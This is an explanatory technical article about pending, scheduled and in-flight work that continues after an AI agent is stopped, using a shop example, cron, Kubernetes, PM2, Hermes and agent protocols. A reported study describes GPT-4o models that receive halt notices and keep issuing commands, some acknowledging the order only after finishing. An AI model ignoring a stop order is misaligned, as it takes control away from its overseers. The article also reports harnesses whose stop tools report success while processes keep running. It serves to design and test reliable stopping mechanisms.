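# Queued, scheduled and in-flight work that runs after an AI agent is stopped

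## What is still set to happen when an AI agent is stopped?

An AI agent is a language model that a program, the *harness*, runs in a loop. The model produces only text, so to act outside the conversation it writes a *tool call*, a request for one action, such as running a command or calling a web service. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the text the model receives next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where every call to the model ends in either a tool call or a message to the user, and the message ends the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which Claude, Anthropic's model, is asked to fix some failing tests. Claude first uses a tool call to run the tests, which shows three failures, then reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. The loop ends when Claude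 reports that the tests pass, because that reply contains no tool call.

### What a stop ends

A *stop* is an order, from a person or a monitoring program, that the agent do nothing further. It usually interrupts the loop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the model waiting for its next instruction, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. While the harness makes no calls to the model, the model can't request new actions. But an earlier tool call may have passed work to another system, which can carry on without the loop.

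Pressing a stop button may not end an agent's task. When a user of Slack, the workplace chat service, presses stop on an agent session, Slack notifies the app that runs the agent. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the app is then responsible for ending the work in progress, cleaning up and confirming to the user that it has done so. Google's Gemini Spark, a personal agent that can browse the web, has two stop buttons. The one in the browser's side panel ends only the browsing, and Gemini then looks for another way to continue the task, possibly through a browser on a remote computer. The one in the Spark text box cancels the task completely, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

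### The shop example

*Pending work* is everything the agent has started or scheduled that has not yet taken effect. For example, an email due to go out this evening is pending until the email service sends it. To see the different forms pending work takes, suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds, prices and messages to customers, and the owner stops it at 14:00 on a Monday.

Two seconds earlier, at 13:59:58, the harness sent a refund request to the payment provider, and it has not yet received a reply. The request is an *in-flight action*, which means the harness has already sent or started it but does not yet have the result.

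The agent had also written a batch of messages to customers and put them in a message queue. A queue stores tasks until a separate process, called a *worker*, carries them out. At 14:00 the queue still holds 400 messages. The workers send 20 a minute, so the queue will be empty at 14:20. An owner who remembers it at 14:10 can still stop 200 of the messages.

Two more items are *scheduled work*, tasks stored with a time or a repeating pattern of times. An email service is holding an announcement to send once, at 17:00. Cron, the standard Unix scheduler, starts a price update at 02:00 every night, with no end date.

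A *webhook* is a standing instruction to send a web request to an address whenever a given event occurs. The shop's sales platform sends a request to the harness for each new order, and the harness starts a new run of the agent to handle the order. No schedule shows when the next run will start, because that depends on when a customer buys something.

Finally, a *durable workflow* is waiting to send a customer a reminder in three days about an unpaid invoice. A durable workflow is a multi-step program that saves its progress after each step so that it can continue after a crash. This one shows no visible activity for most of the time between its start and finish.

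| Item | Form | Who holds it | When it fires | Does it need the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | In flight | Payment provider | At any moment, if it has not already | No |
| 400 customer messages | Queued | Message queue and its workers | 20 a minute until 14:20 | No |
| Announcement email | Scheduled, once | Email service | Monday, 17:00 | No |
| Price update | Scheduled, repeating | Cron on the shop's server | Every night, 02:00 | No, it runs a script |
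| New-order webhook | Triggered by an event | Sales platform | At each new order | Yes, each order starts a new run |
| Invoice reminder | Waiting in a durable workflow | Workflow engine | Thursday | No |

Five of the six items can take effect without another call to the model. By the time the owner opens the shop on Tuesday, all 400 messages and the announcement will have gone out and the prices will have changed, even though the agent has stayed off.

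### Why agents hand work over

A model does nothing between calls. If a software build takes forty minutes, a harness that keeps the loop going must either hold a tool call open until the build finishes or call the model repeatedly to check whether it is done. For work that depends on an outside system, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends the simpler approach of checking the system at intervals and reacting to what has changed. Claude Code can choose the interval itself. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check, short while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is happening.

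Where a schedule should be stored depends on how reliably the work must run. Claude Code offers three places. A task inside a session fires only while the program is open and idle, so closing the terminal halts it. A task in the desktop app needs the computer to be on but no open session, and a cloud task needs neither. Anthropic suggests the cloud for work that should run reliably without the user's machine. Cloudflare, whose network hosts agents, saves their scheduled tasks in a database, and its *Schedule tasks* lists survival of agent restarts as a feature. Customers have good reason to want this, but a scheduler built to keep working after an agent crashes will also keep working after someone stops the agent, unless someone has programmed it to treat the two cases differently.

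Cost is also a reason to use scripts. Anthropic advises using them for steps that do not vary, because running a script is cheaper than paying for a model to reason through the steps again. The shop's price update is one example. Once the agent has written the script, there is no benefit in paying a model to redo the work every night.

### Scheduling in agent products

In January 2025, scheduling was new to ChatGPT and available only to subscribers. Fortune (2025) described the feature, Tasks, as suited to reminders, such as daily guitar practice, and to summaries of the financial news at market close. Bonifacic (2026), in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*, reported in August 2026 that free accounts had gained access and that paid accounts could have a prompt run when something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists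 a limit of three active tasks for free accounts and fifteen for Pro accounts. Tasks that react to events can run up to 30 times an hour across one user's account, so up to 240 runs could happen while the user sleeps for eight hours. If an action that sends a message or changes outside data needs the user's approval, as it may, the task pauses until the user reviews it.

Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's beginner's guide, *Automations* (April 2026), gives weekly reviews and morning briefings as typical uses. According to the developer manual, also titled *Automations*, Codex can create and update these recurring jobs itself when a user describes the task in conversation. The jobs run unattended, and without asking for approval where the organisation's policy allows it. Claude Code also gives its model tools to create, list and delete scheduled tasks, up to 50 per session. The person who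 stops an agent may therefore never have seen its schedule as the agent recorded it.

The clearest case for businesses is Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs both the harness and the machines behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* listed scheduled execution among the service's components. Scheduled deployments then entered public beta on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026); until then, a team that wanted a Claude agent to run at 3 a.m. had to set up and connect its own scheduler. A customer now supplies a cron pattern, a time zone and an opening message, and each scheduled run starts a new session. One organisation can have 1,000 such deployments. Early users named in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* include Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce group, which produces weekly and monthly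 reports this way, and the start-up Ando, where agents watch hiring and sales channels and follow up when a next step falls due.

The service controls a session and its schedule separately. An operator can interrupt a running session by sending it an event, as Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains. Pausing the deployment stops later firings but lets running sessions continue, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*. To stop both tonight's session and tomorrow's, the operator has to interrupt the running session and pause or archive the deployment. Archiving the deployment ends the schedule permanently, and archiving the agent archives its deployment in the same operation. A spending cap is no substitute for these steps because it applies to each run separately, so a deployment with a $20 cap can spend about $20 every time it fires.

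Google's Spark accepts schedules tied to a time or an event, such as a delayed flight that prompts a new itinerary. Google warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies, runs scheduled agents on the user's own *credentials* (the keys, tokens or accounts that let a program act on another system). According to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*, these credentials expire every 14 days unless the user refreshes them, so a forgotten schedule in Gemini Enterprise eventually stops running.

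### Jobs that run fixed code and jobs that wake the agent

Scheduled jobs differ in what they run, as well as when. The scheduler in Hermes, an agent from the AI developer Nous Research, supports two kinds of job. An ordinary job starts a fresh agent session with a prewritten prompt. A job in "no-agent" mode runs a script and delivers its output unchanged, with no model involved. The agent may well have written that script, since Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* invites users to ask Hermes to write one and schedule it.

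Hermes treats agent jobs and script jobs differently when the gateway, the background program that hosts its agent sessions, is down. If the machine's own cron is still triggering the Hermes scheduler, the scheduler runs the script jobs but skips the agent jobs, which run after the gateway comes back, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. In that case, shutting down the gateway to stop the agent would only postpone the agent jobs, and the script jobs would keep running.

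A fixed script runs as written, and an operator can read it beforehand. A job that wakes the agent is less predictable, because the model decides again what to do, perhaps with different information, and may create more pending work. To prevent runaway loops, Hermes by default withholds its scheduling tool from sessions that the scheduler started, though a setting lifts this restriction. However, a job that wakes the agent has to go through a harness, which can block it. In the shop, only the webhook wakes the agent. If the owner's stop ended only the current run, the next order will start the agent again, but if it also blocked new runs, the order will wait for a human.

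An agent that wakes after a stop may also have no record of it. Hermes jobs run in sessions with no memory of the user's current chat, so a stop order typed into that chat at 14:00 does not reach a session that starts at 02:00 unless something outside the chat records it. Codex also offers a "thread automation", which returns to the same conversation at intervals. The order would still be in that conversation's history, but a new prompt to continue would follow it. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a research system that its developer ran for 23 days with a single operator. The agent's main loop takes input from the operator, a scheduler or a program that checks an email inbox, so the other two sources can still supply input when the operator sends nothing.

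If a Claude Code user presses Esc while a loop that sets its own pace is waiting, the loop's next wake-up is cancelled. Esc does not cancel tasks that the user scheduled by asking Claude directly, which remain until somebody deletes them, or fixed-interval loops, which continue until the user cancels them or seven days pass.

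## What happens to an action that is under way when the stop arrives?

The refund request left the harness two seconds before the shop's owner stopped the agent at 14:00. Whether the customer gets the money depends on how far the request had travelled by then, and the harness may have no evidence of the outcome.

### The path of one tool call

The refund starts as a tool call, which the harness can still block. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which authorising a proposed action is a separate step that must happen before the action runs. Until the harness sends the request, the refund exists only in software the owner controls.

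| Where the refund is | What a stop can still do |
|---|---|
| The model is writing the tool call | Prevent the refund, because the harness can discard the unfinished reply |
| The harness has the complete call but has not run it | Prevent the refund, if the harness checks for a stop before it runs the call |
| The request has gone out, but the payment provider has not recorded the refund | Prevent the refund only if the provider detects the cancellation in time and acts on it |
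| The provider has put the request in its own queue | Nothing, unless the provider accepts a separate request to cancel the job |
| The provider has recorded the refund and is sending its reply | Nothing, and the harness may never read the reply |

Even in the first two rows, a stop works only if the harness's builder has planned for it. Some harnesses save time by starting tools before the model has finished its reply. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions drawn mainly from building one harness, Joshi (2026) would allow this only for calls that read data, so a refund would have to wait until the reply was finished. A harness may also check for a stop only once per step, meaning one request to the model and the tool calls that result. If a step contains three refunds and the stop arrives during the first, the other two can still go out. Checking before every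 tool call prevents this.

The harness should also remove any unanswered approval question when the stop arrives. Suppose it had asked the owner to approve the refund. If the question stays on the screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" can still run the refund.

Once the request is on its way to the provider, the stop and the refund are in a *race*. The result depends on which takes effect first, and the owner controls only the stop.

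### What a closed connection tells the server

To abandon a web request, a harness normally closes the network connection and stops waiting for a reply. What the server does next depends on its code. tianpan.co's *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation*, an engineering blog post, describes three possibilities. If the request was for a refund, the server may detect the closed connection before it commits the refund (makes the change permanent) and abandon the work. It may detect the closure only after committing the refund, when it tries to reply. Or it may have queued the request for a worker, which issues the refund ten seconds later and has no connection to check. The harness receives no reply in any of these cases.

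A server usually can't tell whether a connection closed because the agent was stopped or because a laptop went to sleep or a wireless signal dropped. A payment provider would be hard to rely on if it dropped a refund whenever a customer's connection failed, so it has good reason to finish the refunds it has accepted. Once it has recorded a refund, reversing it takes a new transaction, and closing the connection doesn't trigger one.

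Closing the connection works well for stopping the model from writing text. According to tianpan.co, the model provider detects the closure within a few hundred milliseconds and stops generating. Developers used to this may expect the same from a tool that changes data, but a partly completed change can't simply be thrown away like an unfinished paragraph.

Services can offer better ways to cancel. A caller can attach a deadline that the server checks before each operation, or send a separate request to delete a job. The server can also check a cancellation marker just before it commits. But developers at both ends have to build these mechanisms, and an agent's harness can't add them to a service that someone else runs, such as a payment service.

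When a call gets no reply, its outcome is unknown, because either the request or the reply may have been lost. Waiting longer does not show which. Joshi recommends that a harness log every call with side effects before running it. After a crash, the harness can then find the calls that have no result and tell the model that their outcome is unknown and needs checking before anyone repeats them. Some harnesses accept no new messages until a person has dealt with the interrupted work. For the refund, that would mean looking up the order in the payment provider's records.

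### What two agent protocols require

Two open standards used by agents define what a cancellation means. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to servers that provide tools. In its rules, "must" means something is absolutely required, "should" means it is recommended but developers may depart from it for good reason, and "may" means it is optional.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires a server to treat a request sent over the web as cancelled when the client closes the request's response stream (*Cancellation*, 2026). If a server running on the same machine has no separate connection for each request, the client must instead send a cancellation notice with the request's identifier.

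When a cancellation notice arrives, the server should, but doesn't have to, stop processing and free the resources it was using. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, which covers web connections, it should do so "as soon as practical". A server may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the identifier, has already finished the work or can't cancel it. None of these rules requires a server to undo anything.

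A harness and a server can also both follow every rule and still leave the owner not knowing whether the customer has been refunded. After a web client disconnects, the server must not send any more messages about the request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late. This keeps old results out of later parts of the conversation, but the late response might have been the only message showing that the refund went through. The cancellation notice gets no reply either.

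How much work stops depends on each tool's code. The MCP Ruby SDK is a library for building MCP software. Its manual, *Cancellation*, says that the library never forcibly ends a tool. Instead, the library passes the tool a marker, which a long-running tool is supposed to check from time to time. If the tool's author left out that check, the tool runs to the end and the library only withholds the response.

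A cancellation can arrive before the request it is meant to cancel. According to the MCP Ruby SDK documentation, this may happen when the library sends the request and the cancellation notice over separate connections. The server may ignore the notice because it has no request with that identifier yet. If the request then arrives and the server runs it, the program that called the tool still receives an error saying that the call was cancelled.

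The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers tasks that one agent hands to another. In version 1.0, the operation that cancels a task is called CancelTask, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Unlike an MCP cancellation notice, it returns a response. A2A includes an error for tasks that the agent can't cancel in their current state, so the caller can at least learn that the cancellation failed.

A reply that the cancellation succeeded is harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel operation in Google's service, says that callers should expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancellation. That covers messages about the task but may not cover the task's effects. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also explains that A2A is meant for agents whose workings may be hidden from each other. If the shop's agent had passed the refund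 to a separate accounting agent, a successful cancellation would not show whether that agent had already contacted the payment provider.

### Idempotency keys

An unknown outcome also creates a risk that somebody will repeat the action. The Model Context Protocol makes this likely after an accidental disconnection. Under a change it lists, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must resend it as a new request with a new identifier. If the server had already completed the original request, a customer could receive two refunds.

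An *idempotency key* lets a caller retry a request without the action being performed twice. It is a unique value that the caller creates once for each intended action and sends with every attempt. The server stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of performing the action again. If the first request never arrived, the server has no record of the key and performs the action. Tasks in message queues need similar protection because many queues can deliver the same task more than once.

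The key has to stay the same across attempts, so MCP's request identifier can't be used as the key. The harness should also save the key before it sends the request. Otherwise, after a crash, it would create a new key for the same refund, and the payment service would treat the two attempts as separate actions. Both refunds would also go through if the model retried with a new tool call and the harness generated a random key for each call. A key based on the order and the particular refund would block the duplicate, if the payment service supports such keys.

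AI agents often lack protection against repeated actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for counterparts in AI agents to 116 operating-system mechanisms. It found none for idempotency, the property that makes an action safe to repeat, and warned that a retry could repeat an irreversible effect. The paper based this finding on documentation and design and did not test it. It proposes that the harness handle errors before the model reads them and retry only actions that are safe to repeat.

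An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from issuing a second refund, but it does not cancel the first. After a stop, resending the request to check whether it went through would be a mistake, because if the original never reached the provider, the repeat would issue the refund that the owner wanted to prevent. The safe way to check is to send a request that only reads the provider's records.

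### Killing a command and the programs it started

Many tool calls run commands on the same machine as the harness. The operating system can forcibly end these commands, but the harness has to find every process they started.

A harness typically starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts other programs as its children, and those can start children of their own, forming a *process tree*. On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, killing the shell does not automatically kill the programs below it. The system assigns a surviving child to another process, often one called init, and the child keeps running as an *orphan*.

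*Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, from the developers of the agent framework ConnectOnion, describes a test in which an operator approved a command that would do nothing for 120 seconds, then pressed stop. The browser showed the command as interrupted, but the shell and its child were still running on the host machine. The framework had run the tool on a thread, a strand of work inside its own program. Python, the language the framework is written in, can't safely kill an arbitrary thread, so the framework had abandoned the thread and kept its later output out of the conversation, which left the command running.

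The developers fixed this with a *process group*, a set of processes that the system can signal together. The framework now starts each shell in a new session, which puts the shell and its children in their own group. On a stop, it sends the group SIGTERM, a termination signal that lets programs clean up before they exit. If any processes are still running after a short grace period, it sends SIGKILL, which ends them immediately and cannot be blocked. The new test starts a real child process, triggers a stop and checks that the process no longer exists.

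Signalling the process group reaches more processes than killing only the shell, but it can miss some, because a program can move itself into a new group or session, as many background services do. If a command has already sent a refund request to a payment provider, killing every local process will not cancel that request.

### Tests of stop commands

Joshi proposed five *invariants* for a stop, conditions that should hold every time:

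1. Once the harness accepts the stop, it starts no tool and sends no new request to the model.
2. It withdraws every open approval question.
3. Any helper agents that the agent started also stop, and report who stopped them.
4. Whatever the harness later tells the model about the stop is true.
5. The harness exits with its documented code, after running any programs set to run at the end of a session.

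Joshi then tested these in Crewroom, Joshi's own private harness. The first three passed. The last two failed when Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which by convention means success. This happened in all three runs. A model that later read the record could reasonably conclude that the work was unfinished and repeat it.

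As worded, none of the five invariants requires the interrupted command to end. A harness could let the command keep running and still satisfy all five, as long as it reported this to the model. Joshi's suggested test is stricter because it also checks that no child process is still alive.

A forced kill worked better than the ordinary stop. When Joshi killed the harness, again four seconds into a 30-second command, the command also ended in 3 of 3 runs, and the resumed session reported the outcome to the model as unknown. Timeouts had the same fault as the ordinary stop. In a single run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. In 15 of 88 runs of the harness, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

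This was a small test of one harness, run by its developer with a script in place of the model. The three runs can't show how common the fault is, but they do show that a harness can report a command as aborted while the command completes. Stops are also routine. In logs of one person's use of Crewroom, the user stopped 40 turns, and 320 finished normally.

Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found a similar fault in one of them. They had each agent start a background task and then stop it by its identifier, using the mechanism the agent provided. A script issued the tool calls in place of a model, so the results depend only on the harness. They ran the test five times per agent.

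| Agent | Version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.289 | The stop tool reported success, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | 0.160.0 | The harness sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session, which stopped the task |
| Gemini CLI | 0.62.0 | The harness could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

The researchers attribute the unreliable control to task identifiers that can refer to a *wrapper*, a shell that the harness put around the command, while the command itself runs as a separate process. In Claude Code, the command's process kept running after the stop, and init became its parent. Claude Code had also deleted the task from its own list, so anyone relying on that list would have found nothing left to stop. Gemini CLI's identifiers also referred to the wrapper shell, so an operator who killed the listed process by hand might leave the command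 running.

Li and colleagues caught the false report because they took their results from the process table rather than from the agents' messages. However, five runs is a small sample, and by their calculation even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. They also tested a tool that the model uses to end a background task, with no person at the keyboard, so the result does not show what happens when a user presses Esc. They notified the vendors, and later versions may behave differently.

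### Asking the model to stop and ending the loop

In all of these tests, software around the model carries out the stop. Another way to stop an agent is to send the model a message telling it to do nothing further, which works only if the model responds by writing no more tool calls.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested such messages on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a halt notice with instructions to issue no further commands and to report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a separate message in the conversation in the rest.

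Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. When the notice was in the command output, no agent mentioned it in its final message. When it was a separate message, all 20 agents mentioned it, but only after they had finished the work.

OpenAI released both models in 2024, and they are several generations behind its current ones, so these figures are weak evidence about today's agents. Results also varied between models. When the notice appeared in the command output on the same server task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

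There is a good reason for a model to ignore a halt notice in command output. Attackers hide instructions in web pages, files and tool results, so developers try to make models treat such text as data. If a model obeyed every such notice, anyone who could write to a log file could stop it. This does not explain the trials in which the notice was a separate message and the models acknowledged the order but carried on.

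Munirathinam then moved the stop into the harness. A small program scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one, before the model could respond. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, and never ended the loop in 60 trials without a notice. When the same six models had to comply by themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and carried out 195 further actions after the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials. The other five, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials each.

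The perfect score follows from the design, since a model can't act through a loop that has ended. The score mainly confirms that the program worked with each model's way of calling tools. Munirathinam notes that ending the loop would not affect an agent running outside it. Stopping that agent would require other measures, such as killing its process or revoking its credentials.

The program also reads a tool's result only after the tool returns it. In the shop, it could prevent the agent's next refund but could not affect the request that went to the payment provider at 13:59:58.

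## How do schedulers, queues and webhooks carry on without the agent, and how are they cancelled?

Apart from the refund, the shop's pending work at 14:00 was stored as records in systems outside the agent, such as a line in one of cron's files. The invoice reminder was in a durable workflow engine, which also resumes interrupted work by itself. Each system acts on its own record. To cancel the work, somebody has to change that record, but in many of these systems the change does not affect a run that has already started.

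### Cron and systemd timers

Cron keeps a table of jobs for each account on the machine, and each line gives a time pattern and a command. According to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013), the manual for a version used on Linux, cron checks every job once a minute and starts those that are due. The table does not record which program added a line, so a job written by the agent looks the same as one typed by the owner.

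According to Oracle's *Working With cron*, a job runs with the permissions of the account that owns the table, unless it is a system-wide job, which runs with the permissions of the account named in it. If the agent added the price update while working under the owner's account, the script will have the owner's access when it runs at 02:00.

The `crontab` command, documented in *crontab(1)*, lists, edits or removes an account's table. Cron picks up changes without a restart, so deleting the line at 23:00 prevents the 02:00 update. Removing the whole table is quicker, but if the agent shared the owner's account, this also deletes the owner's jobs, such as backups. Jobs in system-wide files or other accounts' tables stay in place.

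Deleting the crontab line at 02:01 doesn't stop that night's update, because cron has already started the script as a separate process. To stop the update, the owner has to kill that process and any programs it started.

Many Linux systems also have systemd, which manages background services and can start them on a timer. A scheduled job has two parts, called *units*, a timer that sets when the job runs and a service that sets what runs. An operator has to stop both, because the timer will otherwise start the service again, and stopping the timer doesn't end a run already in progress. A timer set to start at boot will also start again after a reboot unless the operator disables it.

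Some timer settings described in *systemd.timer(5)* can restart a stopped service sooner than expected. One setting counts the delay from the moment the service last became inactive, so stopping the service starts the countdown to its next run. If a run lasts longer than the interval between runs, the timer by default starts the service again as soon as that run ends, so an operator who kills the run may see a new one begin at once. A timer can also wake a sleeping computer if the hardware allows it, so closing a laptop does not reliably prevent a night-time job.

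It is therefore safer to stop the timer before the service. According to the Arch Linux documentation, `systemctl list-timers` shows the timers in memory in the order they will next fire.

### Kubernetes CronJobs

Kubernetes runs software across a group of machines. For repeating work, it uses a CronJob, which creates a Job at each scheduled time. Each Job creates one or more Pods, which run the program. Which work a cancellation stops depends on which of these objects the operator acts on.

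| Operator's action | Run under way | Later scheduled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the CronJob | Continues | Held |
| Delete one Pod | The Job can start a replacement | Continue |
| Suspend the Job | Pods deleted until somebody resumes the Job | Continue |
| Delete the Job | Pods deleted | Continue |
| Delete the CronJob | Jobs and Pods deleted | None |

Kubernetes' *CronJob* states that an operator can pause a schedule by suspending it, but that this does not affect Jobs that have already started. Several may be running at once, because by default a new Job can start before an earlier one finishes. Editing the CronJob also affects only new Jobs, so if the operator replaces a harmful script with a harmless one, Jobs that have already started still use the harmful one.

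Deleting a Pod may not end the run either, because its Job keeps retrying until enough Pods have finished successfully, according to Kubernetes' *Jobs*. Deleting the CronJob stops both current and later runs. Kubernetes' *Running Automated Tasks with a CronJob* explains that this removes the Jobs and Pods the CronJob created and prevents new ones. However, it also removes objects that an operator might want to inspect afterwards. To keep them, the operator can suspend the CronJob and then each running Job. Resuming the CronJob later may start missed Jobs immediately.

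The Pods use a service account, which is an identity for software. The CronJob's template can specify which account to use. If the agent created the CronJob, the Pods don't depend on the agent's process or its login.

### PM2 can restart a stopped app

PM2 is a process manager, a program that keeps other programs running and restarts them if they crash. Its `cron_restart` setting restarts a program at set times. Suppose the shop's owner ran the agent's harness under PM2 with a nightly restart. If the owner stopped the harness with `pm2 stop` at 14:00, PM2 would start it again that night.

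PM2's *Configuration File* confirms that the "cron also fires when the app is stopped" and then starts the app. PM2's *Single Page Doc* contradicts this, saying that for the same setting to work, the application must be running. An operator who relied on that page would expect `pm2 stop` to prevent scheduled starts.

RunWisp's *PM2 cron_restart runs the script immediately* (2026) reports a test of PM2 7.1.2 in which a job that the testers had stopped by hand ran again at the next scheduled minute. PM2 does print a warning when the job is stopped that its schedule is still active. RunWisp develops a competing scheduler, but PM2's own documentation describes the same behavior.

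According to PM2's configuration page, the schedule also starts programs that have automatic starting turned off. But RunWisp found that these programs never ran, a fault that has been on PM2's public issue list since May 2024. An operator shouldn't rely on this fault to keep a program stopped, because a later version may fix it.

The command `pm2 delete` removes both the program and its schedule. RunWisp also gives a way to remove only the schedule, by restarting the program with the schedule set to zero and then stopping it. But the restart runs the job once more, which may be what the operator wanted to prevent if the job sends messages or changes prices.

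A reboot can also bring a job back, because PM2 can restore a list of programs that the operator saved with `pm2 save`. The job starts immediately at boot if it was running when the operator saved the list, and waits for its next scheduled time if it was stopped. After deleting a job, the operator should save the list again so that a reboot does not restore the deleted job.

### Stop commands in Hermes

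Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, stores its scheduled jobs in `jobs.json`. Each record holds the job's schedule, its prompt, the chat that will receive the result and the next run time, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. By default, the gateway checks the file every 60 seconds and starts the jobs that are due. Hermes has four commands an operator might use to stop this work.

| Command | Run under way | Later scheduled runs |
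|---|---|---|
| `hermes cron pause`, for one job | Continues | Held |
| `hermes cron cancel`, for one job | Cancelled | Continue |
| `hermes cron remove`, for one job | Cancelled | Deleted |
| `hermes pause`, for all jobs | Continues | Held until `hermes resume` |

`hermes pause`, which Nous Research describes as the global emergency stop, keeps scheduled runs from starting but never kills a run in progress. An operator can still start jobs by hand while it is on. To halt all scheduled work without deleting it, the operator has to pause everything before cancelling each run still going, so that no scheduled run starts in the meantime.

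The model can also undo a pause on a single job, because its scheduling tool includes a resume action. Sessions started by the scheduler don't have this tool by default, but ordinary chat sessions do. A later chat session could therefore resume a job the operator had paused, perhaps because another user asked it to.

To cancel a script, Hermes ends its whole process tree. An agent session stops at its next checkpoint, so a tool call already under way may finish. Hermes records either cancellation as a request against one particular run, and cancelling does not reverse anything the run has done.

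Restarting the gateway may not stop a job either. When systemd runs the gateway as a service, Hermes hands each due job to a separate worker process that can survive the restart. This protection depends on the machine's setup, and without it a restart kills the job.

### Interrupted runs in Hermes

If the machine loses power at 02:05, halfway through a Hermes job that started at 02:00, Hermes must either rerun the job after the machine restarts or leave it unfinished. Rerunning it could repeat messages or payments.

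Hermes bases the decision on whether the run could already have had outside effects. Before it starts a run, it moves the job's next run time forward, so the 02:00 run does not start again every time the gateway restarts. It then records a *claim* to mark the point after which the run may have had outside effects.

If the crash happened before the claim, Hermes restores the missed run once and treats it like any other overdue job. If it happened after the claim, Hermes marks the run as unknown, leaves it for an operator to review and never reruns it automatically. To avoid mistaking a slow run for an abandoned one, Hermes marks a run as abandoned only when the process that owned it is gone or has shown no progress for at least two hours.

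Automatic retries follow the same reasoning. If a recurring job fails because of a network error before it has called the model, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, because a run that never reached the model can't have duplicated a side effect. Similarly, if the gateway stops while sending a message that reports a job's result, Hermes records the delivery outcome as unknown and does not resend the message.

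If an operator kills Hermes during a run, that run will not resume by itself. Later runs of a recurring job are separate, and killing the process does not delete their schedule.

### Hosted schedulers and stopped processes

Hermes normally needs a running gateway to check the time, but Nous Research also offers a hosted scheduler called Chronos. For each job, Hermes sets one timer on Nous Research's servers for the next run. When the timer fires, the servers send a web request to the gateway, which runs the job and sets the next timer. Because the request wakes the gateway, the gateway can be off between jobs, and an operator who checked only the machine's running processes during that time would find nothing to stop.

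The global pause still works with Chronos. While it is on, the gateway rejects each request with a "temporarily unavailable" code and an instruction for the hosted scheduler to retry after 60 seconds. The job therefore stays pending until the operator resumes Hermes.

General-purpose cloud schedulers can also retry failed calls. As of 2025, Amazon's EventBridge Scheduler made each call with permissions attached to the schedule itself and, by default, retried failed calls for up to 24 hours. If an operator switches off the receiving program for an hour without disabling the schedule, a call that failed during that hour can still succeed afterwards.

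### Cancelling tasks in Cloudflare Agents

Each row in Cloudflare's database of scheduled tasks lists a function in the agent's code, the data to pass to it and the time to run it. At that time, an alarm wakes the agent and the function runs. According to Cloudflare, the function can do anything a user's request could make the agent do, including sending emails and changing stored data.

The agent's code can list its tasks and cancel one with `cancelSchedule`, which returns `true` if it cancelled the task and `false` if it could not find the task. A `false` result may mean the task has already run, so the operator has to check for its effects.

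A cancelled task can also come back if the agent's startup function creates it. Cloudflare presents that function as a safe place to create repeating schedules, because asking for the same schedule twice does not create a duplicate. But the function runs every time the agent wakes, so if an operator cancels a nightly task and a customer's message wakes the agent an hour later, the function can create the task again. To cancel the task permanently, a developer has to remove or disable the code that creates it.

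Startup code that schedules a one-off task adds another copy each time the agent restarts, unless the developer asks for duplicate checking, and cancelling one copy leaves the rest. A function can also schedule its own next run as its last step. If the operator cancels the listed tasks while that function is running, it can still add a new one when it finishes. A safer function would check a stored "stopped" setting before scheduling anything, and the startup code could check the same setting.

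### Message queues

After a crash, Hermes risks leaving a run unfinished to avoid repeating it. Message queues commonly risk repeating work instead. A queue keeps each message until a worker sends an *acknowledgement*, which confirms that it has dealt with the message. If the acknowledgement does not arrive, the queue delivers the message again. This is called *at-least-once delivery*. The queue should not lose the message, but workers may receive it twice.

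In Amazon SQS, a widely used queue service, a worker acknowledges a message by deleting it. When a worker receives a message, SQS hides it from other workers for a set period, called the *visibility timeout*. SQS does not monitor the worker, so if the worker has not deleted the message by the end of that period, SQS makes it available again, whether the worker has crashed or is just slow.

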